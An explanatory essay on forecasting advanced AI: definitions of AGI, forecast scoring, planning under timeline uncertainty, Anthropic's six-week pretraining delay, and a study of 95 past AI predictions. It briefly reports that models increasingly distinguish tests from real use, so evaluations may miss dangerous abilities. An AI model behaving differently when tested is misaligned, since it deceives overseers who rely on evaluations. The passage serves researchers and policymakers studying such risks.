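# Predicting advanced AI: why it matters, why it is hard, and how three research institutes have approached it

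## What is being predicted, and who set out to predict it

Forecasting advanced AI means estimating what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and how it will affect people. "Advanced AI" is a broad term for systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work. Researchers, governments, investors and AI companies all make such estimates, and since 2000 a handful of organisations have focused mainly on the long-run future of AI. The estimates differ by decades, partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they use the same word for different things, so the terms need defining first.

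### Kinds of advanced AI

The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to Mark Gubrud. In 1997 he described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used in any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book used it differently, to mean AI that has some understanding and control of itself and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built.

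Neither definition included a test, and researchers have been proposing replacements ever since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the RAND research organisation, lists eight definitions in current use. The definition in OpenAI's charter is a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other definitions depend on whether AI can automate AI research, or carry a scientific project from hypothesis to experiment. "Transformative AI" is instead defined by its effect on the world, which must be a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

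Another way to set the threshold is to use psychologists' tests of human ability. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. By their scoring, GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%, with the worst deficits in long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues also use ten abilities, but propose comparing each system with the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults. Scoring above the median adult on all ten is a much lower threshold than reaching the 99th percentile on all ten, but either could reasonably define "human level".

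Surveys of AI researchers mostly concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Older surveys defined this as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Newer ones define it much more strictly, as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasts depend heavily on the wording. In one survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

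Superintelligence is a more distant prospect. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are not intellects. Bostrom points out that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

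Suppose a company builds a system that proves theorems no mathematician could prove, but cannot run an office. It double-books rooms, loses track of what clients agreed to last month and overlooks missing invoices. Someone who equates AGI with expert reasoning will say that AGI has arrived. Under OpenAI's definition, the answer depends on how much of the economy consists of work like running an office, and is probably no. Under the newer survey definition of HLMI, the answer is no, because "every task" includes office work. A prediction of "AGI by 2030" could therefore be right under one definition and wrong under another, so the date is meaningless unless the forecaster defines AGI.

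### Where AI stands in December 2026

The example resembles real systems. The strongest systems on general sale are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, sometimes in large teams. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has also directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents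 for eight days to produce a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported. Models have done less well at ordinary professional work. The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade a colleague's. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported an average of 65% for the two leading models. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

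OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, wrote in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it had "almost" arrived. He counted an AI as AGI if it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. Fable 5.2 wrote him a business plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students, but he doubted it could run the business without a few hours of human help a week.

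The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert date of 2050. Its definition was far stricter, requiring a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts answered in April and May, before the autumn's results, and some might now choose an earlier date. But much of the difference between "now" and "2050" comes from the different definitions.

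### Four questions that people run together

A single sentence about "the arrival of AGI" tends to combine four predictions: what AI will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, how widely people will use it, and what the consequences will be.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, businesses and the public take it up in widely used products. Finally, it begins to measurably affect productivity, employment or national security. The timing of each stage is a separate question, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

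The time between the stages is uncertain. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own adoption. Companies can also restrict access to a capability. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to any paying subscriber, but offers Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to organisations that apply.

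Progress on tests is a poor guide to the later stages. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. They give several reasons. Designers often build benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones, without comparing them to human workers, and favour tasks that are easy to grade. Companies also sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark.

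### Forecasts, scenarios and keeping score

A forecast is a probability for a stated event by a stated date, so that someone can check it later. "AI will change software development" is not a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute obtained a real one when it asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. (Researchers call the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate its task time horizon, and measure it by how long the task takes a skilled person.)

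A timeline is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive, and it works best as a probability for each date. The same panel's headline date for AGI, 2050, leaves out part of its forecast. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 was the date by which it had an even chance of arriving if it arrived this century at all. Together, these give roughly a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050, which is lower than a reader of the headline would suppose.

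A scenario is a detailed story of one way the future could go. Its writers use it to think through consequences, often without giving it a probability. Detail makes the story vivid and useful for planning, but it also makes the whole story less likely, because each added event is one more thing that may not happen.

Resolving a forecasting question means settling it by what happened, under rules fixed in advance. The rules for a mathematical problem might state whether a computer-checked proof counts on the day of its release or only once a journal accepts it. AGI is harder because people may never agree that a system qualifies. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked whether more than half of its own panel will one day agree that AGI exists. A vote can settle that, but the question is then about the panel's opinions rather than about machines. Prediction websites such as Metaculus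 instead use concrete tests, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that these narrower, easier targets make the sites' predicted dates earlier.

Once enough questions have resolved, researchers can measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, answer the same 100 questions. Ann gives 70% to 50 of the events and 20% to the other 50. In the first group 35 happen, and in the second 10 do. These shares match her probabilities, so she is well calibrated. Ben sorts the events in the same way but gives them 95% and 5%. He is overconfident, because 15 of the events he put at 95% don't happen, and at that probability he should have expected only two or three misses.

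A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose a third forecaster, Cat, knows only that 45 of the 100 events will happen, and answers 45% every time. Cat's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish one event from another. Forecasters therefore often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. On the events to which Ann gave 70%, the average is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and over all 100 questions she scores about 0.19. Ben scores 0.23 and Cat 0.25. Ben beats Cat despite his overconfidence because he can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

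A single surprise is therefore weak evidence that a forecast was wrong. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. According to Understanding AI, a group of them gave a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of 2026. One was solved in November. But when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, one in ten of them should happen, so only a long series of forecasts can show whether the 10% was a mistake. The arrival of AGI is a single event, and forecasters have no past arrivals to practise on.

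### From individual writers to organisations

People were predicting advanced AI long before anyone tracked how accurate such predictions were. The British statistician I. J. Good set out one of the central ideas in 1965. He argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This holds only if the difficulty of finding each improvement does not grow faster than the machines' ability to find it.

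*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens hopefully, with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In a passage reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he also called it "more probable than not" that one would be built within the twentieth century, but none was.

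In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Bostrom used arithmetic to support a date for superintelligence. He multiplied the brain's 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and arrived at about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate, scaled up from the human retina, was a thousand times lower. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If computing power kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between about 2015 and 2024. For the software, Bostrom expected neuroscience to reveal enough about how the brain learns for engineers to copy it. He concluded that there was a case for superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century, a period that has not yet ended. He also warned that the doubling trend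 had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

Good and Bostrom wrote about the subject as individuals, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave it an organisation. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its founding to 27 July 2000. By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky started it with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky had concluded that making such a system's values agree with human ones would be a problem, and most of the institute's research turned to that problem, now called alignment. The institute took its present name in 2013. It now holds that extinction is the default outcome of building superintelligence, and it wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

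Three later institutes, based in or close to universities, worked on the long-run future. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Until it closed in 2024, it brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to work on "big-picture questions for human civilisation" (Sandberg, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit founded in 2014, organised influential AI conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has studied the long-run future of AI at Cambridge since 2016.

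## Why plans for advanced AI depend on forecasts

Preparing for advanced AI takes years, and nobody knows when it will arrive. Governments, companies and charities still have to decide what to start now and what to put off, and those decisions rely on a forecast, even if they never write one down.

### The argument and a worked example

Safeguards, laws and research take a long time to produce, and most of them help only if they are ready before the AI systems they concern. The case for starting a piece of work today therefore depends on how likely those systems are to arrive before the work is finished.

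Plans for advanced AI often take years to have an effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, with many of its requirements taking effect later. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal lacked. Research and persuasion are slow too. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to have any real effect. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

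Suppose a government is considering a safety programme that would take ten years, and asks two advisers when advanced AI will arrive. Dora gives a 10% chance that it will arrive within ten years and a 20% chance within fifteen. Emil gives 50% and 70%. The government can start now or wait five years.

| | Dora's forecast | Emil's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being ready in time, starting now | 90% | 50% |
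| Chance of being ready in time, starting in five years | 80% | 30% |
| Loss from waiting, in percentage points | 10 | 20 |
| Loss as a share of the programme's expected value | 11% | 40% |

Waiting also has benefits, because in five years researchers will know more about the systems they are trying to make safe. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to make the programme at least 12.5% more useful on Dora's numbers (90 ÷ 80 = 1.125) and 67% more useful on Emil's (50 ÷ 30 = 1.67). A government that trusts Dora could therefore reasonably wait for better information, but one that trusts Emil would need to expect researchers to learn a great deal in that time.

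The forecast also affects what kind of programme to run. A shorter version might take five years and give 80% of the protection. Dora puts the chance that advanced AI arrives within five years at 4%, and Emil puts it at 30%. The full programme is better on Dora's forecast, with an expected value of 0.90 against 0.77 (0.8 × 0.96) for the short one. On Emil's forecast, the short programme's expected value is 0.56 (0.8 × 0.70), which is higher than the full programme's 0.50.

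This is a simplification, since half a safety programme may be worth something. But it shows why planners need a probability for each date at which their work might be ready, and why a single "most likely" date can mislead them. Ord calculated that a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

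### Which work to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked how the value of an hour spent reducing existential risk depends on when someone spends it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

One reason to wait is that people are "nearsighted" about time, as Ord put it, and see distant threats only in outline. Someone might spend a decade on making self-improving AI safe and then learn that the danger came from something else, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done decades ahead has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

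Other kinds of work also benefit from an early start. A movement benefits more from changing direction before it has spent years going the wrong way. People who are educated earlier can use what they learn for more of their careers. Early recruits have more time to bring in others, and Ord thought an early hour of recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in stages, each of which must be finished before the next can start. Ord was least sure of this last point, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

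He concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend the next decade mainly gaining skills, money and influence and choosing a direction, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or persuade academics to take it seriously.

This advice depended on a forecast. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading researchers. Those dates were 25 to 35 years away. If the experts had said 2025, a decade of general preparation would have taken nearly all the remaining time, and the same reasoning would have favoured starting technical research immediately.

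Ord later added a note about a consideration that his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt had pointed out. If AI comes soon, the few people working on its safety today will have done much of the work that ever gets done, whereas if it comes much later, many more people will have had time to contribute. An extra hour of work on the early case may therefore matter more, even if that case is less likely.

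Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, comparing "soon", meaning within twenty years, with "later", the fifty years after that. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so an extra researcher-year helps ten times as much in the smaller effort.

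The value of extra work on the soon case, divided by the value of extra work on the later case, is then the product of three ratios:

- how likely the soon case is compared with the later one
- how relevant today's work would be to the soon case compared with the later one
- how much work the later case will receive in total compared with the soon one

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. On these figures, AI was four to five times less likely to come soon than later, but extra work on the soon case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later case.

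His first model assumed that work done today has no influence on how much work others do later. He then tried the opposite assumption, that work today attracts more work, which attracts still more, so that a 1% increase in the total so far remains a 1% increase permanently. Under this assumption, the extra time available in the later case is no longer a disadvantage, and what matters is how much work each case has already received. His colleagues' median guess was that the later case had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

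These numbers are very rough. Eight people estimated the probabilities and only five estimated each of the other quantities. Multiplying the lowest answers in the first model gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. The models better support a weaker claim, that a low probability is not enough reason to ignore an early arrival. Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid preparing for an early arrival because they fear looking foolish, since anyone who prepares for an event with a 1% chance of happening will look foolish 99% of the time.

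By 2026 Ord thought that governments, academics and civil society were still doing too little to prepare for an early arrival, but that specialists in AI safety might be doing too much. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at one in five. On that forecast, a book that needs five years keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He guessed that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

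Donors also have to decide when to spend their money. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argued that they should probably spend more right away. The paper estimated that funding from effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, had grown by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. Growth that fast makes saving attractive. But one of the funders the paper named was the FTX Foundation, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in November 2022. One of Cotton-Barratt's reasons for acting early had been that unforeseen events like this can ruin long-term preparations.

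### Acting before the evidence arrives

Planners who wait for better information may get it too late to use it. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change while few people depend on it, but nobody can foresee its harmful effects then. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

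This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could easily correct once they discovered a mistake. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

A related problem is what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks builds up slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report, which drew on more than 100 experts and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, puts this dilemma at the centre of its assessment. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), put the danger of waiting more strongly, warning that a sudden leap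 in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used that wording as a starting point for state policy.

Collingridge was concerned with technologies that become hard to change once society relies on them. The evidence dilemma can arise even when hardly anyone uses a system, because a dangerous capability might appear before anyone has measured it. Waiting may not produce the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test before release may miss a dangerous ability. Published assessments also go out of date. The February 2026 edition of their assessment used evidence from before December 2025 and described AI agents as reliable on some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had directed its team of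 agents for eight days.

Some companies try to avoid the dilemma by deciding in advance what evidence will make them act. For example, a company promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability in testing, it will add a certain safeguard before releasing the model. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. A company that makes such a promise doesn't have to predict the year in which the ability will appear. But it still has to predict how much warning it will get, because a safeguard that takes two years to build won't be ready in time if the warning comes six months before the harm.

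*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. For each risk, it proposes either starting work now or deferring it until there is more evidence about the capabilities involved. The case for deferring relies on a forecast that capabilities won't usually jump suddenly as long as inputs such as computing power grow steadily. The paper also acknowledges that overall progress may speed up, which would leave less warning time even without a jump.

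Demanding strong evidence can be a way to delay regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to protect the tobacco industry around 1965 and fossil fuel companies around 1985. They want early regulation to focus on finding evidence, and propose 15 goals for it. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because doctors had already linked smoking to large numbers of deaths by 1965, whereas much of the evidence that would settle disputes about advanced AI concerns systems that don't exist yet. Still, their proposal is easier to defend than an early ban, because information about AI is useful whether the risks prove large or small.

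### Anthropic's six-week delay

How much extra time is worth depends on what people need it for, as a decision at Anthropic in late 2026 shows. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company would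 extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months. The next day the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published Eli Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, which used the group's model to estimate that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thought this was a slight underestimate.

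The difference arises largely because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Its staff and existing models can keep developing better methods during the delay, and the company can use those methods when training begins.

Both figures can be right, because they concern different deadlines. The delay gives Anthropic six more weeks to improve its security before it has new weights that could be stolen. It gives a government about two or three more days to bring a law into force before AI can do all of Anthropic's research.

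The same essay describes a measure that would slow progress more. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, and Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits, if the company kept them up throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For waits of 60 to 90 days, Lifland's estimates are about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second.

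In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found a similar effect for superintelligence, with 14-day waits delaying it by 37 days. Amodei had earlier written of the benefits of "an extra year or two", but they concluded that his proposals would not gain that much time. Their result only weakly confirms Lifland's, because they used the AI Futures Project's own model.

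Nobody can check these estimates by experiment, because nobody will see what would have happened without the delay. Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, points out that only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start. The post still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's October prospectus told investors of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

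The dispute about days and weeks matters because some forecasters think very little time remains. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this as evidence that AI would probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. Before that, even the group member who expected the fastest progress had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Someone who accepts the new forecast has little reason to start a ten-year programme and strong reason to want a longer pause. Lifland's group wants an immediate pause, followed by an attempt to agree an international slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable.

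### Planning without dates

One response to forecasts that can move by years in a few months is to look for policies that don't need them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too unreliable to base policy on. They recommend resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Governments can hire technical experts, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report accidents and help defenders use AI against hackers. These measures would be useful whether AI changed the world in three years or in thirty.

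There are good reasons to take this approach. Many of the measures are cheap, help with problems that AI already causes, and fit Collingridge's advice to prepare for mistakes instead of trying to foresee everything. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, but they give another reason to value resilience. They expect other safeguards to fail sometimes, and strong infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats would help societies absorb the damage.

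But measures that are useful at any date still cost more at some dates than at others. Suppose a group of hospitals replaces its computers every eight years. If it waits for the normal replacements, better security costs almost nothing extra. Replacing everything now would cost an extra £20 million. If AI-equipped attackers strike the old machines before the normal replacements, the damage will be £100 million. Buying secure computers early therefore makes financial sense only if the chance of such an attack is above 20%.

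Other measures are good on one timeline and harmful on another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and the open release of models, partly so that defenders everywhere can use the models. They acknowledge that these policies could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if anyone built one. They are confident that the benefits outweigh this danger partly because they forecast that AI will take decades to transform society.

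A planner could also look for the option that does least badly whichever forecast is right. One way is to minimise the greatest possible regret, where regret is the gap between the chosen plan and the best plan available. In the government's case, the short programme falls 0.13 behind the full one if Dora is right, while the full programme falls 0.06 behind the short one if Emil is right. Under this rule, the government would therefore choose the full programme, even if it had good reason to be 90% confident in Emil and the short programme therefore had the higher expected value. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord's list of planning mistakes includes minimising regret when one could maximise impact, and treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

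Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case when they doubt that policymakers need precise probabilities. The hospitals only need to know whether the chance of an attack is above 20%, not whether it is 30% or 60%, or what year the attackers will come. But if their advisers disagreed as much as Dora and Emil, with one saying 10% and the other 50%, the hospitals would still have to decide whom to believe.

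## The study of 95 past predictions, and what makes AI hard to predict

One way to decide whom to believe is to look at how earlier forecasters did. In the best-known attempt, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI analysed 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. They reported that the predictions differed by decades, that many placed AI about twenty years after the prediction was made, and that experts gave much the same dates as laypeople. Four years later, the comparison between experts and laypeople turned out to depend on a misread spreadsheet.

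### Turning 257 predictions into 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on MIRI's behalf and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. They defined "prediction" broadly enough to include philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 of the 257 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

Few of the 95 stated a year and a probability. Some gave a range, some reported the views of a group, and some concerned childlike or superintelligent machines. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using these rules:

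- For a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If the predictor dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he took that date unchanged, because the database had about as many of one as of the other.

Turning vague statements into dates required judgement. If someone said in 2000 that AI would come "within thirty years", the date could be recorded as 2015 (the middle of the range) or 2030 (its end). The research project AI Impacts later cleaned the database and tried a different rule, recording the year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median date of 2030 under Armstrong's rules and 2037 under the new one. The database also included Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI for 2207, which he said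 in *AI timeline prediction data* he no longer stood by.

### Wide disagreement and a favourite distance

Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI commonly differed by fifty years. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) returned to the data in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Even after leaving out dates beyond 2100, they found a standard deviation of 26 years, meaning that the dates typically lay about 26 years from their average. Human-level AI can first arrive only once, so many of these predictions must be wrong by decades.

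AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that the overall distribution of predictions can be informative even when individual predictions are far off. The median predicted date of 2030 looks more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2012. But this is weak evidence of the predictors' skill, because the collection mixes six decades of predictions, including some that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that predictors favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 34 of the 95 predictions. A cynical explanation is that predictors choose this range because it is close enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that they may have retired before anyone can check.

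If forecasters were converging on a true date, the time between a prediction and its predicted date should shrink over the years. Someone who expects AI in 2030 should say "forty years" in 1990 and "twenty years" in 2010. AI Impacts found no such shrinkage. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the time to its predicted date was 0.13, which is close to zero and slightly positive rather than negative. This is a weak test because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. The earliest forecasters seem to have been unusually optimistic. All six predictions made before 1980 gave a time below the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance 1 time in 64.

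By 2012, 15 of the predicted dates had passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that these failed predictions had clustered at the same number of years ahead as the ones still open, and suspected that the newer forecasters were repeating old mistakes. But predictions for the near future are the first to fail, so a collection of early failures will always contain mostly short-range predictions. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, answered this objection by pointing out that before the 1990s, no one in the database had predicted a date more than fifty years away. He explained that early sceptics tended to call AI impossible, which gave him no date to record. The early part of the database therefore leaves out many of the people who turned out to be less wrong.

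### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

A popular explanation for hopeful dates is that people want to live to see the technology, especially if it might save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed a "law" in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. He named it after Pattie Maes and Joel Garreau, whose hunches had suggested it, and admitted that he had not checked many predictions.

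Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions. They compared the predicted date of AI with the predictor's expected date of death. Only 12 predictions, or 22%, put AI within five years before or after the predictor's expected death.

This rules out a strong tendency for people to predict that AI will arrive at the very end of their lives. Kelly's wording is looser, since a prediction that comes true forty years before the predictor's death also falls within their lifetime. A better test of the looser version is whether older people predict shorter waits, as they would if they fitted their predictions to the years they had left. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted wait. People may well be too hopeful about AI, but fear of death doesn't seem to be the reason.

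### When experts are worth believing

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to distrust AI experts before they looked at any predicted dates. Psychologists have long known that some professionals have excellent judgement while others with just as much training do not. James Shanteau argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that the difference depends largely on the task. In the studies he reviewed, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly.

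The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of experts such as fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent much of his studying people's errors. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues and enough practice to learn them. A nurse in a neonatal unit can sense that a baby has an infection before the blood test shows it, because there are early signs and the nurse has seen many sick babies. A stock trader has no such cues to learn from, because the share price already reflects any useful public information.

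Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. Confidence isn't a good guide either, since a wrong intuition can feel just as convincing as a right one.

Armstrong and Sotala took a list of ten task features from Shanteau. The last column of this table applies each one to forecasting advanced AI today.

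| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when | Forecasting advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| the thing they judge stays the same | it keeps changing | Bad: the leading methods and systems change within months |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour | Mixed: AI is a thing, but its arrival depends on what companies, investors and governments do |
| they agree on what they are judging | they disagree | Bad: they use different definitions of AGI |
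| the problem is fairly predictable | it is hard to predict | Mixed: growth in computing power is fairly predictable, but new ideas are not |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors | Good: nobody expects perfect forecasts |
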